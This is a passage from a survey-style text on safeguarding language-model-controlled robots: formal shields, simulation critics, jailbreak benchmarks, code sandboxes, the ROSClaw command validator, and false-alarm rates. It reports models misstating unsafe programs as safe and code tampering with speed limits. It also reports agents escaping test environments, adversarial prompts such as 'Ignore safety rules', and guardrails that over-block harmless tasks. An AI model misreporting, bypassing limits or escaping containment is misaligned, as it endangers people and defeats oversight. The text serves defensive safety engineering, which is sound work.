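The researchers tested each of four types of robot in 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps. Without the shield, the robots broke the rules 495 times when a person gave the instructions and 560 times when a language-model planner did. The planner's total fell to 356 when it received explanations of its unsafe proposals. With the shield, the robots broke no rules in any of the three cases.

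This perfect record is limited evidence of safety, because the researchers counted violations of the same rules that the shield enforces and ran all the tests in simulation. They list sensor noise among the problems they still have to solve on a physical robot.

The shield also cut the robots' average speed by 35% in a test with vague or playful requests, where it changed about 7% of the commands. It is designed to change a command only to satisfy the rules, so whether a change was necessary depends on how strict those rules are, which the study did not examine.

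### Rehearsing the plan in simulation

Logical rules about steps such as "go to the shelf" do not cover how the arm moves on the way, so a robot can follow every rule and still swing its elbow into a lamp. One solution is to run the robot's program in simulation and inspect the movement.

Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, built a system of this kind for people without robotics training. The user describes a task, GPT-4o writes a program, and a simulator computes the position of every part of the arm at each moment. Five checks, which the researchers call critics, then look for:

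- collisions or near misses between the gripper and objects
- parts of the arm that move too fast
- "spearing", when the gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point
- pinch points, where two parts of the arm come so close together that they could trap a hand
- movements that take up too much of the workspace

Each check returns "OK", "warning" or "error" with an explanation. The user can press a button to send this explanation to the language model, which then revises the program.

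The researchers also tried putting the same rules into the language model's instructions and asking it to check its own program. Over three tasks, the programs averaged 6.3 out of 10 with this method and 7.7 with checks on the simulated movement. GPT-4o often described its program as safe although the arm moved too fast or hit something. Sometimes it had added a command to slow down, but the motion was still unsafe.

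In a study with 18 participants, half had access to the checks. Their programs scored about 1.2 points higher on the two easier tasks and 1.7 points higher on the hardest, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. The scores came from the same five checks, so the study shows that people can fix the problems the checks detect, but not that the programs were safe in other respects. The study did not count how many unsafe programs the checks stopped or how many safe ones they wrongly rejected. One participant did get stuck because a correction kept the arm away from an object without finding a route over it.

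Pinch points were the hardest problem to fix. The checks detected them, but the language model often could not remove them, partly because its set of commands offered few other ways to move the arm. A system for real use should therefore refuse to run a program with an unresolved error. It also should not let users choose which safety checks to run. RoboCritics does, and one participant ignored the speed check because they assumed the robot would be behind a barrier.

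Whether a plan succeeds in rehearsal also depends on what the simulator includes. RoboCritics uses a fixed scene and a simplified grip, so a bottle that would slip out of a real gripper could stay in place in the simulation. Friction, soft materials and collision forces are generally difficult to simulate.

Engineers can easily forget to include detection delay in a simulation. If the simulated robot detects people instantly, the simulation leaves out the 10 cm that the example robot's arm travels at full speed before it starts to brake.

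The largest gap in a rehearsal is predicting how people will move. If it assumes that a colleague stands still, the result may be out of date within a second. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4.8 m during a three-second robot movement. A rehearsal can find mistakes in the program, but the robot still needs distance monitoring and speed limits that respond to where people are.

### What a proof leaves open

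Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies the formulas that express its safety rules, whatever plan the language model proposes. A second, trusted language model writes those formulas, and the researchers acknowledge that the robot is safe only if the formulas match what the designer meant. They attribute the attacks that succeeded to missing or unsuitable rules. In some tests, for example, the trusted model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

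SafeGate has the same weakness in a different place. Its decision stage follows fixed rules, but its list of hazards comes from a language model. If the model misses a hazard and reports no other problem, the decision stage authorises the request. The template library doesn't catch the omission, because the system consults it only for hazards the model has found.

The description of the scene can also be wrong. The SafeTap shield limits the robot's speed on slippery ground, but if the sensors classify a wet floor as dry, the robot may run across it without breaking the formal rule. RoboGuard needs an accurate map, and the researchers warn that a badly corrupted one would cause safety failures.

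People make mistakes in formal rules too. The corrected bottle rule from earlier, F h → (¬h U s), contains another error. Suppose the example robot scans a bottle of water, hands it over, then fetches a second bottle and hands that over without a scan. The automaton has been in "satisfied" since the first scan, so the plan passes even if the second bottle contains drain cleaner. A better rule is:

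G (h → c)

Here c means that the robot has scanned the label of the bottle now in its gripper and found a permitted drink. This closes the gap in the formula, but the rule now depends on the software setting c correctly.

"Eventually" is another source of errors. One of Rodríguez and Sánchez's rules requires the robot to slow down eventually after moving at high speed. Since the rule has no deadline, a robot that has run fast for an hour has not yet broken it. A designer who wants the robot to slow down within two seconds has to write that limit into the formula.

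Engineers can find some of these errors by testing each rule on plans whose correct result they know, including harmless ones such as the towel delivery. This is harder with RoboGuard because it generates new formulas for each scene, so nobody can review them all in advance. A reasonable compromise for the example robot is for people to write and test the form of each rule, while the language model fills in only the names of objects and places. The model could still leave out the loading bay, but it could not produce a rule with the wrong logic.

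Huang and colleagues describe another safeguard, SAFER, in which a separate language model adds safety checks to the plan without relying on the planner's context. The second model can catch the planner's mistakes, but two models with similar training may miss the same hazard.

### Relying on the model's own judgement

If a language model has to interpret the rules anyway, designers could skip the formulas and train or instruct the model to recognise danger. A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that guides the model's decisions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes ways to generate such rules automatically, adapt them to particular surroundings and amend them when they lead to poor judgements.

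The same paper introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests whether a model understands which actions are unsafe. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its first robot models of that name, describes the score as the share of yes-or-no answers that agree with human judgement. The company also trained one of these models on similar questions, so a high score could partly reflect familiarity with the format.

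Later versions of ASIMOV more closely resemble a robot's actual tasks. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which added generated videos, more scenarios based on real injuries, and tasks with physical constraints. In July 2026 the company presented ASIMOV-Agentic, which Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* describes as a test of whether a model can detect that a command will lead to harm.

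Google DeepMind's latest results, published with Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026, include ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open test of whether disguised requests can make a robot do something unsafe. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of the attempts, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which cites Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5% for the same two models. Neither report explains why the figures differ. UA.News reports 1,500 prompts, so the two rates for Argon would correspond to about 8 and 18 successful attacks.

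Both sets of figures come from the company, and Infobae notes that nobody outside it has verified them. Neither article reports how many harmless requests the system refused. A model can reach a perfect safety score by blocking most requests, as SafeGate's comparison with plain language models showed.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 reviews its reasoning while it acts. In the company's tests, safe task completion rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. These increases are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 43% rise could be from 20% to 29% of tasks or from 60% to 86%.

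Outside tests of earlier systems were less encouraging. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that Robocurve, a company that evaluates AI-controlled robots, found that the robots exceeded its accepted level of risk in 27% of tests. According to the Iranian news agency Mehr, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to stab a doll representing a baby, but it put a can on a lit burner and a tool in a toaster. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither covers Gemini Robotics 2.5.

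Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* also combines the model's judgement with physical and operational safeguards, and compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with its own holes. Robocurve exposed one such hole by deliberately blurring the camera images, which raised the share of tests that exceeded the risk limit from 27% to 88%. A model that cannot see a hazard clearly has little to base its judgement on, but a speed limit in the motor controller still works because it does not depend on the camera.

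## Sandboxing generated code and validating an agent's commands

Some planners write a computer program for the robot instead of a list of steps. The robot moves while the program runs, so a mistake in the code can hurt somebody. The code may also reach files, networks and settings unrelated to the task. A sandbox limits what the code can reach. A command validator is software that restricts the robot's actions by accepting or rejecting each request the code makes to the robot, according to a fixed policy.

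### When a language model writes the program

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a language model could turn a plain-language request into Python code for a robot. The code combines functions that the designer provides, such as one that finds an object in the camera image and one that sets the robot's speed. It can contain loops and calculations, so the robot can react to what its camera detects. The model also sets the numbers in the code. When a user asked for a movement again "but faster", the model doubled the speed.

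A program of this kind for the example robot might begin:

```
while not detect("bottle"):
    drive(forward=0.1)
```

The robot drives forwards at 0.1 m/s until its camera detects a bottle. If there is no bottle, the loop never ends and the robot covers 6 m in a minute. If there is one, the loop ends, but no line resets the speed to zero, so the robot may keep moving until a watchdog stops it. Both mistakes can happen without malicious intent.

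Such mistakes are still common. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks. When the models had to write one program without feedback, none matched the 88.5% average success rate of programs by experienced robotics programmers. A system that revised its code after feedback and combined several attempts did about as well as the human programs, or better, on four of the seven tasks. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), nine AI agents that could also revise their code succeeded in 2.7% to 73.3% of attempts at 25 simulated tasks.

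Without restrictions, a program has the same permissions as the software that started it. On the robot's main computer, it could delete files, send camera images to a stranger, raise a speed limit stored in software, or send commands straight to the motor controller. It could also start a second program that keeps running after the task ends. A model might do some of this without any harmful intent, such as changing a speed limit to get rid of an error that the limit caused in its program.

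### The layers of a sandbox

The first layer inspects the code before it runs. Liang and colleagues' system rejects any program that contains import statements, names that begin with two underscores, or calls to `exec` or `eval`, two functions that run text as code. This kind of check allows anything not on its list, so the version Liang and colleagues describe would not catch, for example, Python's built-in function for opening files.

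*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes a more thorough inspection. Software converts the code into a tree that shows its structure, then searches the tree for system calls, network access and file access. If the estimated risk is high, the system rejects the program or asks a person to approve it. Even a thorough inspection leaves some questions open, such as whether the search loop above ever ends, which depends on what is in front of the camera.

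The next layer is a list of permitted functions, which is safer than a list of forbidden ones because anything the designer forgot is unavailable. The designer also decides how much each function can do. A function that picks up a named object can plan a path and check it for collisions, whereas a function that sets joint angles leaves both to the generated code. Fu and colleagues found that models succeeded more often with the first kind, which is also the safer kind, on the tasks they tested. The disadvantage is that the model can't invent a movement that nobody wrote a function for.

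Such a list gives weak protection if the generated code runs inside the robot's control program, because the two share memory and permissions. Engineers can instead run the code in a separate process, which has its own memory and which the operating system can stop without affecting anything else. A container also gives the code its own files and network connections.

Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend running every program in a new container. The system creates the container from a minimal template, copies in the code, runs it, collects the output and destroys the container, so no changes made inside it carry over to the next task. The design assumes that an attacker may already have compromised the model, so the protection does not depend on the model behaving well.

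Del Rosario and colleagues accept lighter isolation for low-risk steps, such as reading data. On a robot, a program that can move a motor should always count as high-risk. Containers share the operating system's kernel with the rest of the computer, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. A virtual machine isolates the program more strictly but usually takes longer to start.

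The container also needs limits on time, memory and network access. A time limit of 10 seconds stops the endless search for a bottle after 1 m instead of letting the robot continue down the corridor. A memory limit prevents a faulty program from slowing down the robot's other software. The program needs a network connection only to the command validator.

Finally, the designer has to choose what the robot does when the program crashes or runs out of time. The robot may not stop when the program ends, because the motor controller may continue with the last command it received. The sandbox therefore has to send a stop command when a program ends for any reason. The watchdog stops the robot if the sandbox itself fails.

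### A small example: Act-Observe-Rewrite

*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) used several of these layers on a simulated robot arm. A language-model coding agent writes the arm's controller in Python. After each attempt at the task, the agent examines camera images and a record of what happened, then rewrites the controller.

The system compiles each new program in an isolated namespace, which keeps its variables separate from those of other software. If the program does not compile, lacks a required function or crashes when it starts, the system returns to the last working version. While the program runs, the system clamps each component of the gripper's movement to between −2 and 2 and the gripper setting to between −1 and 1. If an error occurs during a step, the system sends a zero action.

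With these protections, the agent reached a 100% success rate at lifting a cube after three calls to the model and at putting a can in a bin after two. It needed 20 versions of the program to reach 91% at stacking one cube on another. All the tests took place in simulation, where a bad program can't cause physical damage.

A physical robot would need stronger protection. A namespace keeps names separate but doesn't restrict permissions, so it is a much weaker boundary than a container. The zero action works only because this arm receives changes in position, so zero means "stay where you are". On an arm that receives joint positions, a row of zeros would move every joint to its zero angle, possibly hitting a person on the way. On an arm that receives torques, zero could let a raised arm sink. The example robot's tool receives velocities, so zero is a reasonable default as long as the rate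 limit still permits full braking.

### Slow checks belong before the movement

According to Maloyan, starting a new container takes 200 to 500 milliseconds, while taking one from a pool prepared in advance takes about 50 milliseconds. With a new container, all the checks together add 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. This delay is acceptable before the robot moves because the model takes about as long to write the code.

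This is far too slow to do during a movement. The example robot receives a command every 50 milliseconds, so even starting a prepared container for each command would take all the available time. At full speed, the tool could travel 30 to 80 cm in 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. The system should therefore inspect the code and start the container once, while the robot stands still. Only quick checks, such as comparing a speed with a limit, belong in the control loop. Kumar divides the work similarly and runs the language model only between attempts.

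Maloyan's procedure also checks the program's output before releasing it. This works well for a calculation or a document, because software can hold back the result. But a robot program moves the arm while it is running, so a check at the end comes too late. One solution is for the program to compute the whole movement first so that the system can simulate it. That doesn't suit a program that reacts to the camera as it runs, so the system has to check each of the program's commands.

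### What a sandbox lets through

A sandbox protects the computer, but a robot's sandbox is meant to let motor commands through. A program with a 10-second time limit and no access to files or the internet can still swing an arm into someone's face in the first second.

Kumar's stacking task shows how little a sandbox can detect. In every remaining failure, the gripper pushed the lower cube out of position while placing the upper one. The program ran to the end, so no error triggered a zero action, and the clamp only limited the size of each movement. If the lower cube had been a cup of hot coffee, the gripper would have spilled it even though the sandbox was working as designed.

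The system therefore needs a second gate that examines what the program asks the robot to do.

### How ROSClaw checks a request

ROS 2 is a widely used software framework in which a robot's programs exchange messages over named channels. One channel might carry camera images and another velocity commands. Programs can also start longer tasks, such as driving to a place on the map, and change each other's settings.

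In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) built a layer between language models and ROS 2. The model makes requests through eight tools rather than writing a free-form program. It can, for example, ask to publish a message, read a sensor or start a navigation task. A validator allows or blocks each request before it reaches the robot.

The validator first checks whether the request uses a permitted channel or task, because a model could otherwise get around a speed limit by using another channel or changing a setting. ROSClaw automatically finds everything the robot can do and describes it to the model, but the model may use only the permitted functions. On TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, the model was allowed to send velocity commands, set navigation goals and read sensors, but not to change settings.

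For velocity commands, the validator then checks the speed v and the turning rate ω:

‖v‖ ≤ 1.0 m/s and |ω| ≤ 1.5 rad/s

The second limit is about 86 degrees per second. The first limit applies to the combined speed, which avoids the problem of clamping each component separately.

ROSClaw rejects a request that exceeds a limit and returns the reason to the model, which can then propose something else. If the request were clamped instead, the robot would perform a slower version of the movement, perhaps without the model being told that its plan had changed. After a rejection, the robot has to wait for a new proposal, and the models tested took 1.3 to 2.3 seconds on average to respond.

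Some models kept repeating a request the validator had just blocked. This accounted for 19% of all failed tasks and 31% of failures with Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest of the four models tested. ROSClaw had no automatic limit on these repeats, although Cardenas and colleagues plan to add one.

A log records every request, including those the validator blocked, along with the decision and the reason for it. After an incident, investigators can use the log to see whether the model proposed something dangerous or the cause lay downstream of the model. ROSClaw also has an emergency stop that works independently of the AI agent.

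The velocity limits cover only direct velocity commands. If the model sets a navigation goal, the validator can check whether that kind of task is permitted, but the navigation software chooses the speed. The same limits must therefore be set in the navigation software and in the layers below it.

The validator also does little to prevent collisions. An optional guard blocks forward movement when an obstacle is within 35 cm, but the validator runs only when the model makes a request. If the robot keeps moving at 1.0 m/s, it could travel 1.3 to 2.3 m before the next request. Cardenas and colleagues leave obstacle avoidance to dedicated controllers that react in less than 0.1 seconds.

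### Four models under the same limits

Cardenas and colleagues tested ROSClaw on three robots with four language models. Ten adversarial prompts, such as "Go as fast as you can" and "Ignore safety rules", measured how often each model proposed something outside the permitted limits. Each model received every prompt ten times on the TurtleBot3 and five times on each of the other robots. The table gives the share of these trials in which the validator had to block at least one request:

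| Model | TurtleBot3 (wheels) | Unitree Go2 (four legs) | Unitree G1 (humanoid) | Ordinary tasks completed on TurtleBot3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 12% | 14% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 16% | 20% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 34% | 38% | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% | 54% | 66.8% |

On the TurtleBot3, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest rate, 4.8 times that of GPT-5.2, which had the lowest. This ratio is imprecise because the 95% ranges are wide, at about 34% to 53% for Llama 4 Maverick and 5% to 16% for GPT-5.2. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 could be due to chance. The models date from early 2026, and Cardenas and colleagues do not treat the ranking as lasting. The more durable result is that swapping the model can change how often the robot depends on its validator, even if nothing else changes.

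The rates were higher on the legged robots. Cardenas and colleagues explain that these robots have more functions, such as different gaits and arm movements, so there are more ways to request something that isn't permitted.

Telling the model the limits helped. Removing the numerical limits from GPT-5.2's instructions while still enforcing them raised the share of TurtleBot3 trials that led to a blocked request from 9% to 12%. In ROSA, a similar framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, adding the limits to the instructions reduced the rate from 22% to 14%. A designer should both state the limits to the model and enforce them, because even in the best case 9% of trials led to a blocked request.

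The validator blocked every request outside the limits. As with the SafeTap shield, this shows that the software enforced its own rules, but not that the movements it permitted were safe. Those movements varied a lot. When a user said "Shake and bake", an American expression for hurrying up, Claude Opus 4.6 turned the robot left and right and then drove it forwards at 0.5 m/s, while Gemini 3.1 Pro drove it in a spiral, both within the limits. A designer therefore has to choose limits within which any movement is safe, including movements nobody would expect from the request.

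### Closing the other routes to the motors

A validator is useful only if every command has to go through it. If the generated code can publish velocity commands directly, it can bypass the check, whether through a bug or by design.

ROS 2 includes security tools that can prevent this. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) describes authentication, which uses digital signatures to verify each program's identity; access control, which limits the channels each program may use; and encryption, which keeps outsiders from reading messages or resending old ones. In *SROS*, White (2016) had proposed similar protection for the first version of ROS, along with profiles that restrict which parts of the computer each program can use.

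*SROS2* (2022) explains that the developer has to define the policy for who may do what in ROS 2, which the software then stores in a permissions file. Programs that need the same protection can share an enclave, a group with common permissions. A tool can also generate the policy by observing which programs use which channels. This saves work, but if a test program is sending velocity commands at the time, the policy will permit it to do so from then on. Somebody therefore has to read the generated policy and remove any permissions the robot does not need.

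On the example robot, the policy could let the generated program publish only on a request channel and reserve the velocity channel for the validator. A faulty program could then request 3 m/s but could not send that command to the motors.

Access control does not check what a message contains. If a bug makes the validator send a 3 m/s command, the message still has a valid signature and goes through. An intruder with full control of the main computer could also sign commands with the validator's keys.

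### Why the safety controller needs its own hardware

Several designs separate the rules from the model but keep both in software. In *AEROS* (2026), a policy engine enforces permissions and safety rules independently of the agent's logic. A similar layer in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) also monitors the robot and can interrupt it, let a person take over, or start a rollback or recovery. Rollback is of limited use on a robot because restoring a changed setting does not reverse physical harm such as a burn.

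If these layers run on the same computer as the generated code, one fault, such as a crash, a memory shortage or an intruder taking control, can disable all of them. In 2026, AI agents from more than one developer got out of their test environments and into outside systems they were not supposed to reach, so relying on a software boundary alone would be unwise where people could be injured.

The separate safety controller suggested earlier for the example robot therefore needs its own processor as well as its own sensors. A technician could change its limits on site with a key and a cable, not through the main computer. This separation also helps the manufacturer meet its legal duty to protect safety-critical software.

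The main computer may still need a way to ask for stricter limits, for instance when the robot carries hot oil. The controller can allow this safely by always applying the lower value:

limit in force = min(fixed limit, requested limit)

If the fixed limit is 1.0 m/s, a request for 0.3 m/s takes effect but a request for 3 m/s does not. An intruder could use this function to slow the robot down but not to speed it up.

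The emergency stop needs the same independence. *A Standard Interface from LLM to Robot Actions*, a proposal on a robotics forum, makes the emergency stop an ordinary ROS message, which may never arrive if the message software has crashed. A crash is one of the situations in which people need the stop, and a button wired to the motor power would still work.

*A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, posted by Julio on the same forum, describes a design that leaves the device's own safety function running underneath the AI software. Julio reports using it on a mobile robot, a robot vacuum and a television, but nobody else has tested it yet.

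Like other safeguards close to the motors, a separate controller has too little information to replace the validator or the plan check.

### One request through all the layers

Suppose a colleague tells the example robot, "Quickly bring me the water bottle from the shelf." The planner writes a program, and the following could happen:

1. The inspection finds that the program loads a library for internet access and rejects it. The model writes a new version without the library.
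2. The system takes a container from the pool in about 50 milliseconds. The program inside can run for 60 seconds and connect only to the validator.
3. The program requests an arm speed of 1.4 m/s because the user said "quickly". The validator rejects this and returns the limit of 1.0 m/s. The program ends with an error before the robot has moved.
4. The model lowers the speed to 0.9 m/s, which takes about 2 seconds. The validator accepts the new request and logs both attempts.
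5. While the arm is reaching for the shelf, another colleague walks towards it. At 0.9 m/s, the protective separation distance is about 0.91 m. When the person comes closer than that, the safety controller triggers a protective stop, and the tool comes to rest within 19 cm.
6. The program is still running and sends its next command. The validator rejects all commands until the safety controller reports that the area is clear.

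The last step is easy to forget. Without it, a program with no information about the stop could resume from an unexpected position as soon as the motors have power again.

None of these steps checks what the bottle contains, so the robot still needs the plan check and its rule about scanning labels.

### How often safeguards block harmless work

Two rejections delayed the colleague in this example by several seconds. The first may have been unnecessary, since the program might never have used the internet library. If so, the rejection counts towards the benign intervention rate.

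*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines a general intervention rate as the share of steps with an active intervention, averaged over all runs:

ρ = (1/N) Σ (steps with an intervention in run i / all steps in run i)

N is the number of runs. This rate includes justified interventions, so engineers have to calculate the benign rate from harmless runs only.

It also matters whether they count steps or whole tasks. A movement of 10 seconds on the example robot consists of 200 commands. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless commands, and these errors are independent, the share of harmless movements with at least one interruption is:

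1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

In practice, false alarms often cluster, for instance whenever the robot passes the same shiny surface, so they would affect fewer movements than if they were spread out. But a false-alarm rate measured per command can still make a safeguard seem far less disruptive than its users find it.

Because most requests are harmless, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. In an unverified report, a commenter on Julio's post says their own safety check is triggered in about 4% of harmless runs. At that rate, a robot that performs 200 tasks a day would be interrupted unnecessarily about eight times. If one task in 1,000 is harmful and the check catches it, there are about 40 false alarms for each real one. People who have to approve each blocked task will soon stop reading the warnings.

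*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails, which are AI models that check for harmful requests to robots and similar agents. Using text alone, they wrongly flagged between 2.68% and 26.76% of safe tasks. The rates were higher when the guardrails checked the detailed plan, probably because verbs such as "cut" look more dangerous out of context. The agent completed 61.87% of the safe tasks without a guardrail, but only 45.15% with the strictest one. Adding a camera image reduced false alarms but also made it easier for attacks to get through.

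Studies of software agents, which act on files and email instead of motors, show that a safeguard's settings can strongly affect how often it blocks legitimate actions. In *Parallax* (2026), a safeguard blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration and 18 of 50 in its strictest. A classifier trained to recognise malicious text caused 14 of those 18 blocks by mistaking ordinary actions for attacks. With only 50 trials, the true rate of wrongly blocked actions in the default configuration could still be almost 6%.

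*SafeClaw-R* (2026) reports that its system wrongly blocked or delayed actions in 7 of 205 safe cases. Some of these errors came from rules that matched individual words, which flagged a request to discard email drafts as risky. In another test, the system allowed all 1,010 harmless code samples, which suggests that code inspection can work with few false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a case in which formal monitors caught most attacks but also interrupted 29.3% of harmless runs.

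A safeguard that reacts only to physical measurements can interrupt harmless work if a sensor reports a hazard that isn't there, for example because of dust or glare, or if its threshold is stricter than necessary. A limit of 1.0 m/s, for instance, blocks a movement at 1.2 m/s even in an empty corridor at night. Julio argues that only sensor errors can cause such interruptions, which is too optimistic. His argument is stronger on diagnosis, since each interruption has a measurable cause that an engineer can look up and correct, which is harder when a language model flags a plan as suspicious.

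The designer can make false alarms less disruptive by choosing a milder response when the danger is uncertain. The example robot, which slows down for distant people, could also ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. The log should record the cause of each intervention so engineers can find the rule or sensor that causes most of the unnecessary ones.

A developer should also publish the benign intervention rate together with the share of harmful actions the safeguard blocks, both measured at the same settings. Otherwise, the developer could easily report the share blocked under a strict configuration alongside the benign intervention rate from a more relaxed one.
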